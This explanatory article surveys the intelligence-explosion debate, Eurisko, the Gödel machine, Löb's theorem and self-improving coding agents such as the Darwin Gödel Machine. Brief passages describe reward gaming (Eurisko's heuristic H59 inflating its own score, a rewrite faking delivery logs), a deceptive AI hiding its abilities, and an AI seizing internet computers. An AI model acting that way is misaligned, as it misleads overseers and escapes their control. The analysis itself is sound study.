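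As evidence for falling recalcitrance, Bostrom cited Moore's law, assuming that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort grew. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that semiconductor research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so keeping the same pace took far more researchers and money.

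That correction does not defeat the argument. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it grew about three-million-fold over those 43 years. A year's growth took 18 times as much effort at the end of that period as at the start, but it added millions of times as many transistors, so each additional transistor took far less effort. If intelligence rose in proportion to transistors, recalcitrance in Bostrom's sense fell too.

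Thorstad's stronger point is that intelligence does not rise in proportion to the number of transistors. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power has produced roughly linear gains in performance. If each doubling of transistors adds only one fixed step of intelligence, the effort per step, and therefore recalcitrance, rose eighteenfold.

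Whether history supports Bostrom therefore depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers had noticed the same problem in his own argument, which might work on one scale but fail on a logarithmic version of that scale. Thorstad asks proponents of an intelligence explosion to supply a measure that rises exponentially. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has been growing exponentially, so it is one candidate. But nobody has shown that a system able to complete tasks twice as long is twice as good at designing its successor.

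### Thorstad's wider case

Thorstad says that research gets harder as the easiest discoveries are made, just as fishing in a pond gets harder once the easiest fish are caught. In the United States, a billion dollars of inflation-adjusted research spending produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that the difficulty lies in the problems rather than the researchers, so AI researchers would face it too.

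He also warns against extrapolating from a steep curve. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues fitted a model to world population data in which population became infinite in 2026. The world now has a little over 8 billion people, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that the total would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If developers can speed up the steps that take nine-tenths of a process's time without limit but cannot change the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. New chip factories, mines and power supplies take time to build. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2013 that an intelligent system will look for ways around whatever is slowing it down, unlike the uranium in a reactor, which never pushes a control rod back out. That is a good reason not to treat today's bottlenecks as permanent, although some may be unavoidable.

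Thorstad argues that sustained growth of this kind is improbable to begin with, and that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence for it. He doesn't claim that any of these obstacles makes an explosion impossible. Diminishing returns alone cannot settle the question, because the amount of research may grow faster than its difficulty. In the earlier model, where an AI's knowledge and thinking improved each other, growth became infinite even when better thinking got steadily harder to find. Measured returns to AI research are a better test than general examples of ideas getting harder or easier to find.

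### Chollet: intelligence needs surroundings

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, challenged a more basic premise by arguing that there is no general intelligence for an AI to increase. In his view, all intelligence belongs to a wider system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up without human contact do not acquire language. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem.

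Yudkowsky answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the real world is not a random sample of possible problems. He illustrated this with three ways of predicting whether a coin will come up heads:

- **A fixed guess** of 73% works well for one particular coin and badly for most others.
- **Laplace's rule** gives heads a probability of (M + 1) / (M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails this is about 67%. The rule can learn any coin's bias.
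- **A person** can also spot a repeating pattern of one head and two tails. Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads for every toss.

If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, none of the three would do better than a 50% guess. In a world with patterns, each is more general than the one before. Humans can likewise walk on the Moon, although they didn't evolve there.

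The evidence about children has a similar weakness. Children have almost always grown up among other people, so natural selection never favoured brains that could develop without them. Children's need for other people therefore doesn't show that a mind with different needs is impossible to design.

The reply refutes the claim that general intelligence cannot exist. It does not answer a more modest version of Chollet's point, that even a very general mind has to learn about the world by observing it, and some observations take a long time.

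Chollet also argued that recursive systems tend to grow linearly in practice, which is compatible with Bostrom's equation. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, as in the last row of the table, the AI's extra effort and the extra difficulty cancel out, and growth is linear. So this objection is also about recalcitrance, and whether growth counts as linear again depends on the scale used to measure intelligence.

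### Yudkowsky: several routes

In 2013, Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes in terms of the multiplication factor k, the average number of further improvements that one improvement triggers.

- **Fizzle:** k is below 1. Suppose that 1,000 units of mental work produce a gain equal to their natural logarithm, 6.91. Reinvesting that gain makes 1,006.91 units, whose logarithm is still only 6.91 after rounding. Millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would then achieve little more than one.
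- **Combustion:** k is slightly above 1. AI gradually takes over more of the economy's mental work, and growth speeds up everywhere. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- **Explosion:** k is well above 1 even for the quickest improvements, such as rewriting code or obtaining more computers. The AI doesn't have to wait for a new chip factory before it can improve again.

His argument for the explosion has four main premises:

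1. Returns on better thinking do not diminish steeply, at least for some distance beyond the human level.
2. An AI can use its gains to improve its own software and hardware.
3. Enough of those improvements are quick.
4. The gains stay mostly inside one system.

Without the fourth premise, there could still be an intelligence explosion but not a FOOM. His evidence for the first premise was the evolution of the human brain, but by the keyhole argument, that evidence leaves the rate of returns uncertain. The third premise corresponds to Chicago Pile-1's second threshold, above which delayed neutrons no longer determine how fast the reaction grows.

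In December 2008, Yudkowsky called recursion the biggest contributor to a sudden gain but nowhere near the only one. He thought that a cascade might take a fairly simple AI to the point where it could do AI theory, and that the insight it gained there would start a much faster phase. Several routes could therefore lead to the same explosion, and ruling out one would not rule out the others. But every route has to bring the AI to a point where quick improvements sustain themselves. An argument that k, the average number of further improvements each improvement triggers, stays below 1 at that point would count against all of them.

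### The gap between chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky also argued that a jump in capability could come before any self-improvement. He took the wide gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans, despite their similar brains, as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold, where adding one last component makes a system far more capable. If so, human programmers might add that component to an AI without realising it.

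He cautioned that the gap between chimpanzees and humans may be the result of a cascade, since they separated long enough ago for many changes to accumulate. Natural selection also can't build a system that doesn't work until its last part is added, because every intermediate animal has to survive. If the decisive change was in motivation, such as greater curiosity, AI might not make the same jump.

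Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares the evolutionary gap between humans and chimpanzees with the history of AI research. Seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of about 500 million years of animal evolution. The same fraction of the history of AI research, counted from the mid-1950s, is about one year. The article calls the comparison forced, and nothing suggests that AI has to develop at the same relative pace as evolution.

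In the 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano replied that evolution was not primarily selecting chimpanzees for their ability to use technology, do science or build a culture. Simple changes could have made them much better at all three, but would have been of little benefit to a chimpanzee. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs excellent products but forgets to set up a sales department, then sees sales rise overnight when it finally does. AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so they should find such easy improvements early and leave no large gap to close.

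Yudkowsky answered that humans were not selected for nuclear engineering either. The abilities they needed to make hand axes and outwit one another turned out to be general enough to build a reactor. He accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality, but he didn't think this made a smooth path likely.

Christiano's reply considerably weakens the analogy because it explains the human jump without assuming a threshold that every designer would meet. But it does not rule out a threshold in AI, because developers can select only for what they can measure, and some combination of abilities may have little visible value until the last one is added.

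### Do worse versions come first?

Christiano argued more generally that people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they can build a very good one. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should therefore arrive before AI that is excellent at it. He still expected runaway growth, but thought the mediocre systems would start it.

Christiano turned this into a prediction about world output, which now doubles about every 25 years. He predicted that it would double within a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Annual growth would rise from less than 3% to about 19% for four years before reaching 100%. "Slow" takeoff in this debate is therefore extremely fast by historical standards. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

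Yudkowsky gave counterexamples: the Wright brothers did not enlarge an aeroplane that almost worked, and nobody dropped a weak nuclear bomb before the one that destroyed Hiroshima. AI Impacts' survey of past technologies suggests that such cases occur but are uncommon.

He also doubted that output would give a warning. Governments might keep self-driving cars off the road long after they worked, and a deceptive AI might hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act. Either could make Christiano's prediction about output wrong without making the underlying progress less gradual.

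Thorstad's arithmetic on bottlenecks shows how a gradual process could still end in a sudden speedup. If AI does half of all research tasks in almost no time, research goes at most twice as fast. At 90% the limit is ten times as fast, and at 99% it is a hundred. Mediocre systems would arrive first, as Christiano expects, but automating the last few per cent of tasks could speed up research more than all the earlier automation did.

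### A sudden supply of computing power

Yudkowsky's other reason to expect a jump is the resource overhang. The slow AI in his example, which still has fifty years of improvements to make, could take over computers on the internet, or rent them legally if it could earn the money.

How much this helps depends on the returns to hardware. Yudkowsky suggested that ten thousand times as much computing power might make an AI of middling sophistication improve only ten times as fast. The fifty years would then shrink to five, which is a large change but not a FOOM. If the speed of improvement rose in proportion to computing power, the fifty years would shrink to about two days.

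He also expected every later improvement to the AI's code to have more impact, because it would run on ten thousand times as many processors, and so it might lead to more improvements. This could raise k from below 1 to above 1, as adding uranium to a pile can, and the overhang would then start a recursive process. Without that feedback, the AI would get a single boost and continue at its new speed.

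Yudkowsky's evidence for good returns was again biological. The brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold over roughly five million years, and their abilities rose faster than the logarithm of brain size. But the gain was not due to size alone, because natural selection was also changing how those brains worked. Yudkowsky thought these software improvements had mattered far more than the growth in size.

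The scenario fits today's AI less well than the small programs he had in mind. Leading models run on specialised chips in data centres, and ordinary computers scattered across the internet would be a poor substitute. AI developers also buy as many of these chips as they can afford, which leaves less hardware unused. However, a model that gained control of several large data centres would still have an overhang.

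Yudkowsky also described an overhang in speed. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, while a 2008 processor could carry out two billion steps a second. If programmers learned to use such hardware efficiently for thinking, the first good design might think much faster than people from the start.

### What scaling changed

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, changed Yudkowsky's mind about where recursion was necessary. He later said he was surprised by how little complexity a system needed before it began to generalise, and how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He could now imagine developers scaling a system to somewhat above human level without the recursive self-improvement he had once thought necessary. In that scenario, capability could rise quickly well before a FOOM, and AI might then stay below superintelligence for a while.

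Yudkowsky discussed the mistake in a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He said he had concentrated on the most interesting way for AI to improve and missed a duller one, which was to get results by using ten thousand of Google's AI chips. He still thought his argument about recursion was correct about a later stage. He said he had always meant recursion to explain how general AI would go far beyond people, not how AI would reach human-level generality.

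Ngo objected that the original argument assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would happen first and make recursion less important. Yudkowsky agreed and said one lesson was to state such assumptions openly.

His 2008 posts only partly support the word "always". In one route he described, an AI less intelligent than its programmers improved itself to the level of a very smart human. He also considered an AI that programmers pushed fairly smoothly to average human ability while it did little to improve itself. He thought this less likely and wrote that it would count against him to some degree.

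According to Soares and Bensinger, Soares's institute, which had published much of this work, emphasized recursion because it was mainly answering people who thought that AI could not go far beyond humans, or that growth would continue at its usual pace after it did. Recursion was a simple reason to doubt both claims. For Soares and Bensinger, the important conclusion was that a sufficiently intelligent AI would quickly become far more capable than people, whether or not the first such system worked by rewriting its own code.

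They acknowledged that before deep learning, Yudkowsky's best guess had been a "seed AI", a small and well-understood program that would take over improving itself. They also accepted that the institute had been slow to see how far deep learning might go. A reader replied that this was still an understatement, because the institute's website in about 2006 had presented building a seed AI as its goal. The objection is convincing because recursion was part of the institute's plan as well as an answer to its critics.

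The success of scaling therefore weakens the case that AI needs recursion to reach human-level ability, but it leaves open whether recursion would take AI far beyond that level. The arguments compare as follows.

| Argument | Mechanism needed | Does it need locality? | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Recursion | No | A machine that designs better than people may not keep improving on itself |
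| Chalmers | Recursion with proportional gains | No | Gains may shrink before they add up to superintelligence |
| Bostrom | Recursion with low or falling recalcitrance, perhaps helped by an insight or more hardware | No, except for his forecast that one project would dominate | Improvements may get harder faster than research effort grows |
| Yudkowsky's FOOM | Recursion with k well above 1 for quick improvements | Yes | Slow steps may set the pace, and rivals may copy the gains |
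| Chimpanzee–human gap | A threshold in general ability, without recursion | No, unless one project is to gain a decisive lead | Evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas developers aim for useful systems |
| Resource overhang | A sudden supply of computing power, with recursion if growth is to continue | Yes, if one project is to pull ahead | More hardware may bring only a modest, one-time gain |

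## Why did early self-modifying programs stall?

People had built small recursive programs long before the 2008 debate. The best known is Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began planning in 1976 and developed at Stanford University. Eurisko could change the rules it used to look for improvements, whereas a compiler that optimises its own code makes the same kinds of change every time.

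### Rules that edit rules

Eurisko grew out of Lenat's earlier program AM, the Automated Mathematician. AM began with 115 ideas about sets and a few hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "look at extreme cases". By combining and altering ideas, it reached addition, multiplication and prime numbers. Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that 62.5% of AM's ideas were good at first, but fewer than 10% were after about 200 discoveries. AM then began proposing ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, thought AM stalled because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the new subjects it moved into.

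Lenat therefore stored Eurisko's heuristics in the same form as its other ideas, so that heuristics could work on heuristics. *EURISKO* (1983) describes each idea as a record divided into labelled slots. A heuristic had slots for when to use it, what to do and how well it had worked.

A slot called Worth held a score from 0 to 1,000. In a war game, for example, the energy gun's Worth began at 500 and fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to be immune to the gun. A separate score measured how useful each record had been to the program's research. For the energy gun, this score fell from 500 to 400 after comparisons with other weapons produced nothing of interest.

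Lenat gives an example of the program editing a heuristic, which he called H12:

1. H12 had often succeeded, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything that often succeeds.
2. The program made a copy of H12 that applied when any one of its conditions held, instead of all of them.
3. The copy came up for consideration much more often than H12, but was no more often relevant.
4. The program deleted the copy and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.
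5. Most of these rules were probably too sweeping, so the program followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept two.

A heuristic could even work on itself. *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes a heuristic for specialising any rule that was sometimes useful and sometimes a waste of time. The heuristic itself fit that description, so the program made specialised versions of it, one of which was useful.

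### Winning a war game

Eurisko's most famous success was in Traveller, a game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules fill more than a hundred pages, and each ship has about 50 design choices. Lenat, who had never played, entered 146 ideas from the rules by hand and supplied a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko then altered the fleet, simulated battles and turned the differences between winners and losers into design rules. One of these was that the best value for almost any setting was just short of the most extreme one allowed.

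Eurisko arrived at a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Most of its opponents at the 1981 national tournament had about 20 ships with one huge gun each. In a typical battle, after four exchanges of fire, Eurisko had lost 50 ships and its opponent had lost 19 of its 20. Eurisko won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and it won again with a very different fleet. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

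Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 win and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. During the program's 1,300 hours of computing, he checked the results about every 12 hours, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. In one simulated battle, a small lifeboat survived because no enemy weapon could hit it. Lenat's 1983 paper does not mention any human role in adding such a ship to the fleet, but a year earlier, Lenat and colleagues wrote that Lenat noticed its value one morning and that Eurisko had not fully recognised it.

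### Designing circuits

Lenat's team also used Eurisko to design three-dimensional computer chips, a field so new that it had no human experts. The program arranged small blocks of material and calculated what each arrangement would do. An unguided search tried a design every 0.9 seconds. A search guided by about a hundred heuristics took 30 seconds per design but found good ones far more often.

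The team reported that the share of valuable designs rose from one in 10,000 to one in ten, which would cut the average time to find one from two and a half hours to five minutes. But elsewhere the same paper puts the unguided rate below one in a billion, at which finding a valuable design would take more than 28 years on average. Lenat later put the rate at about one in 500 plausible candidates, so the one-in-ten rate may have reflected early luck.

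The best designs came from a general heuristic to make things more symmetrical. One was a compact device that performed two logical operations at once, which Gibbons made in his laboratory in April 1982. The invention depended on applying a good heuristic to circuits, not on Eurisko improving its heuristics.

### What the self-editing achieved

Eurisko's record at improving itself was much weaker. In about 500 hours of work on elementary mathematics, it considered a thousand new ideas and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable heuristics, or about one every 45 hours. None of the 11 was a powerful rule specific to the subject. Lenat had hoped the program could also rewrite the code that chose its tasks, but every attempt introduced bugs.

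One of Eurisko's heuristics, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited until he found that it looked for highly rated discoveries and added its own name to the list of discoverers. Other heuristics used similar tricks. Because they could rewrite any of Eurisko's code, they could have removed any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat finally made a small part of the code impossible for them to change. In Yudkowsky's terms, he had to restore part of the protected level that recursion is supposed to open to modification.

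### Too little insight or too little knowledge?

In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky argued that Eurisko lacked insight. It could alter a heuristic and record what happened, but it had little understanding of why the heuristic worked. Each improvement therefore led to fewer than one further improvement on average (k stayed below 1).

Lenat first attributed the stall to the form of the code. He had written AM in Lisp, a programming language whose design draws heavily on mathematics. Many mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, and a small change to the code often gives another meaningful idea. But heuristics could take more than a page, and almost any small change made them useless. Lenat divided them among more and more slots until the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. Useful variants then became common, although the program needed a new kind of slot for about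 every seven heuristics it found.

Lenat later decided that this had not been the main problem. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), he and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wrote that AM and Eurisko probably had enough methods but knew too little about the world. They compared the programs to a campfire too small and isolated to set a forest alight. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), Lenat added that most learning happens at the edge of what the learner already knows, so a program that knows more can learn faster.

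This was the reasoning behind Cyc, the project that Lenat began in 1984 to enter everyday knowledge by hand. The 1987 paper estimated that fewer than a million entries would be enough, and that entering them would take 200 person-years and $50 million over about a decade. After that, Cyc was supposed to learn by reading and eventually make its own discoveries. In *CYC* (1995), Lenat reported that 100 person-years of work had produced about a million rules, such as that a person must be awake to eat. He thought Cyc was approaching the point where it could learn from text, but the acceleration he had hoped for never came. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), he still argued that machine learning would be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge.

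Cyc's failure is stronger evidence against Lenat's remedy than against his diagnosis, because language models have since acquired broad knowledge by training on text. Eurisko's success at Traveller is more direct evidence against the diagnosis. Eurisko knew almost nothing about the world, and Lenat thought this had helped because the program had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like.

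The difference more likely came from how easily the program could test its ideas. A simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes and produced a clear result. Testing a heuristic took about ten times as long as testing an ordinary idea, because the program might have to use the heuristic to produce a dozen new ideas and then test each one. Eurisko could therefore judge fleets much better than changes to itself. Either insight or broad knowledge would have helped it predict which heuristics were worth testing.

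Most of this evidence comes from Lenat. Haase, then at MIT, wrote in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had not fulfilled its apparent promise and that no generation of automated super-mathematicians had followed. *Found*, a post on a retrocomputing forum, reports that AM's source code, and possibly Eurisko's, is in public archives, so others may be able to check Lenat's account.

### A machine that waits for proof

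In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that would judge changes to itself perfectly, at least by its own assumptions. He called it the Gödel machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown how a formal system can make statements about itself. It would work as follows:

1. The machine starts with an ordinary program for its task, such as running a warehouse. A second program, the proof searcher, runs alongside it.
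2. Its memory holds a list of axioms, which are statements it takes to be true. They describe its hardware, all its starting software, its surroundings, and the rules of logic and probability. They also define its goal as a utility function, u, which gives a number for the total future success it can expect.
3. The proof searcher systematically tries out possible proofs. It looks for a rewrite of the machine's code together with a proof that u(rewrite now) > u(leave the code alone and keep searching).
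4. If it finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. This can replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality in step 3 includes the value of any better rewrite the machine would find later. Suppose the warehouse handles 10 parcels an hour and will run for another 1,000 hours. Any rewrite shuts it down for 5 hours. The machine has found a rewrite that would raise the rate to 12, and after another 20 hours of searching it would find one that raises it to 15.

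| Choice | Parcels handled |
|---|---|
| Never rewrite | 10,000 |
| Make the first rewrite and stop searching | 11,940 |
| Make the first rewrite now and the second when found | 14,790 |
| Skip the first and make only the second | 14,825 |

The first rewrite is better than no rewrite, but its shutdown loses more than the rewrite gains in the 20 hours before the second is ready. The inequality is therefore false, so a machine with true axioms could not prove it.

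### What the theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal", meaning that making it has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. The machine therefore won't make a rewrite that brings a small gain now but prevents a larger one later.

The guarantee depends on the axioms being true, and consistent axioms can be false. If a warehouse plan leaves out a wall, for example, the machine could correctly prove from it that a new route is faster, then send its vehicles into the wall. Even if the axioms are true, a rewrite can turn out badly through bad luck, because the theorem concerns expected utility.

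It also depends on the utility function. If u counts the deliveries recorded in a log, a rewrite that fills the log with false entries could pass the test. This would be the same kind of exploit as H59's, except that there would be a proof that it raises u.

The theorem also does not guarantee that a Gödel machine will ever improve, since it would still hold if the machine searched forever without finding a suitable proof.

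### Why no useful one has run

To prove that a rewrite helps, the machine needs axioms that describe its surroundings well enough. This may be possible for a sorting program, whose inputs and correct outputs have exact definitions. A program that runs a warehouse must also deal with tired workers, torn labels and late lorries. Nobody can write down exact laws for all of these, and a proof that covered them would be enormous.

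Many good changes also have no known proof that they help. Researchers adopted the Transformer because models that used it performed better in experiments, without any proof that it would beat the LSTM. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepted that his machine would have to ignore any improvement whose value it could not prove.

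Even when a proof exists, finding it can take too long. If each step of a proof offers ten choices, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 steps. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. Schmidhuber's method tries short programs that generate proofs, which is much faster if the proof has a simple pattern. But the machine also has to prove something about what its future search would find, without first running that search.

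### Trusting a successor

Another obstacle arises when a machine tries to replace itself with a successor that also acts on proofs. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*.

Suppose that a machine approves an action only after proving it safe, and that its successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms. The machine can't check all the successor's future actions in advance, since the successor is meant to work out things the machine has not. It therefore needs the general principle that if these axioms prove an action is safe, then the action is safe.

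The principle sounds harmless, but the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system of this kind can't accept it in general. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can already prove P. The argument uses a sentence, S, that refers to itself:

1. Let S say "if the system can prove S, then P is true".
2. If the system can prove S, it can also prove that it has done so. Putting these together, it can prove P.
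3. Suppose the system accepts that whatever it proves about P is true. Then if it can prove S, P is true.
4. That is exactly what S says, so the system has now proved S.
5. It follows from steps 3 and 4 that P is true, so the system has proved P.

A system that trusted all its own proofs could prove every statement, true or false, including "0 = 1" and "this dangerous action is safe", so its proofs would be worthless.

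A machine can avoid the problem by choosing a successor with weaker axioms. It can consistently include an extra axiom stating that the weaker system's proofs are reliable, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. A machine that started with ten such axioms, each stating that the proofs of the system below it are reliable, could approve a chain of only ten successors.

People trust colleagues who reason as they do because they accept high confidence in place of proof that those colleagues are always right. An AI could do the same. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that lets a reasoner trust its own later beliefs in a limited sense, but it is far too slow for practical use. Löb's theorem is therefore an obstacle to self-improvement that relies on proof alone, not to self-improvement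 in general.

### One edit in both machines

In Lisp, EQUAL tests whether two things have the same contents, while EQ tests whether they are the same item in memory. EQ is faster, but it treats two copies of a list as different. Lenat reports that Eurisko discovered the connection between these tests and replaced EQUAL with EQ in parts of its own code. A few replacements made the code faster, but most introduced bugs.

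A Gödel machine would replace EQUAL only after proving that it and the faster test always gave the same answer at that point in the program, and that the time saved justified the change. If its axioms were true, it would make none of Eurisko's mistakes, but it would also keep EQUAL wherever it could not find a proof. More recent coding agents test their changes instead, so they can make many more improvements but risk accepting some bad changes.

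## What have self-improving coding agents achieved?

Most self-improving coding agents follow the same loop. A language model reads and edits the program that directs it. Other software then tests the new version on a set of tasks. If the new version does well enough, it joins the pool of versions that later rounds can start from.

The program that the model edits is its scaffold, and most edits change the prompts, tools or workflow. Prompts are written instructions to the model, such as "read the error message before trying again". A tool might be a command that opens ten lines of a file instead of the whole file. The workflow is the order of the steps, for example writing three solutions and then choosing the best. Some agents make these changes during a task. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools while fixing software.

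The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, usually stay the same. The agent is like a carpenter who rearranges the workshop and writes better checklists but doesn't become more skilled. Because the model generates the changes while its own weights stay fixed, the weights are a protected level in Yudkowsky's sense. For this reason, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, did not consider their system full recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term more broadly, including for cases where people still do almost all the work or where the gains soon taper off.

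### An improver that works on itself

The Self-Taught Optimizer begins with a short program called an improver.

1. The improver receives another program and a function that scores it. It asks a language model for several better versions and returns the one with the highest score.
2. The researchers then give the improver its own code to improve.
3. The new improver works on its own code in turn, and so on.

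The second step needs a way to score improvers. Zelikman and colleagues used the average result of an improver's work on n tasks:

û(I) = (1/n) Σ u(I(s)).

Here s is the starting program for a task, I(s) is the version that improver I produces from it, and u is that version's score.

The main task was to work out a hidden rule from examples. Each example was a string of ten 0s and 1s with a label for whether certain unknown positions held an odd or even number of 1s, and some of the labels were wrong. With GPT-4, the improvers from the first three rounds did better on average than the original improver.

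With the weaker GPT-3.5, average performance fell, although its original improver had scored slightly higher than GPT-4's (65% against 61%). Only 12% of its 25 runs improved performance by at least 3%. One method it proposed was to replace pieces of text at random in a few lines of code. A short program for the task often still worked after this, but the changes damaged the improver's own code, and the damaged improver then carried out the next round.

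Zelikman and colleagues also tested one of GPT-4's better improvers, produced after four rounds, on five new tasks without further changes.

| New task | Score with original improver | Score with improved improver |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying a list of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Dividing a network into two groups | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Finding the hidden rule with no wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
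| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

The gains therefore carried over to other tasks, though by very different amounts. The table doesn't show that the improved version was better at improving itself, and Zelikman and colleagues warned that a system can get better at other tasks without getting better at self-improvement. There were also too few rounds to show whether progress would have flattened.

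### Comparing a changing improver with a fixed one

A coding agent's rising score does not prove that self-improvement is getting easier, because the score would probably rise even if the agent never changed the part of its code that tests and revises the rest. A more informative experiment would start two copies of the same agent and let only one of them change that part. If that copy scores higher after the same amount of time, its changes to that part probably helped.

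Researchers can test an agent in the same way by starting two runs from the same version. In one run, each new version can make the next changes. In the other, the original version makes every change. The difference between the final scores shows how much the agent gained from having improved versions make the changes.

A changing improver can outperform a fixed one even if progress is not accelerating. If the fixed improver adds 10, 5 and 2 points in successive rounds, and the changing one adds 10, 8 and 6, the changing one has become better at making improvements, but its gains are still shrinking.

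Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, made this comparison with a full coding agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but relies on tests instead of proofs. It starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, and then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few children are more likely to be parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
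2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its code, which becomes its child.
4. The child attempts the test tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of problems from SWE-bench, a test based on real problems in open-source Python projects, up from 20% for the first agent. A leading open-source agent designed by people solved 51% of the same problems. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves more precise editing commands and learned to make several attempts and have a model choose between them.

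The next table compares the full method with three restricted versions. Its Polyglot figures differ from those above because they come from a smaller set of tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

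The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points even when the original agent made every change. Letting later agents make the changes added another 11 points, so nearly two-thirds of the gain needed no recursion. The archive made a larger difference than recursion, because without it a bad change affected every later round and the score barely moved.

The later agents were also more reliable editors. In the full method, 51% of new agents (about 41 of 80) could still edit code, compared with 33% (about 26 of 80) when the original agent made every change.

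But the full method took about two weeks and $22,000 on SWE-bench, while the run with a fixed improver cost about $10,000. Spending more on the second run might have narrowed the performance gap, although Zhang and colleagues found that its gains tapered off early. Much of the money went on testing. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so testing 41 working agents would have cost around $14,000. Eurisko had a similar problem, since it could test a battle fleet with far fewer resources than it needed to test a change to its own rules.

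### Did the changes help other models?

Zhang and colleagues then gave the best agents different language models. The SWE-bench agent had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the Polyglot agent had used o3-mini for its test tasks.

| Test | New model | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
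| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The SWE-bench changes helped both new models, but the Polyglot changes barely helped. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the simple starting agent's Polyglot score from 14.2% to 32.0%, a slightly higher score than 80 rounds of self-modification had achieved. Perhaps many of the Polyglot changes made up for weaknesses that the stronger model did not have. On SWE-bench, the starting agent gained nothing from the newer Claude model, while the evolved agent gained almost ten points.

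The agents also carried some of their skill from one test to the other. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. The one that evolved on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. Checks on unfamiliar tasks are important because self-editing programs can raise their scores without getting better at coding.

The full method was still ahead of the fixed improver after 80 rounds, but nobody reported a longer run, so it is unknown whether its performance would have levelled off.

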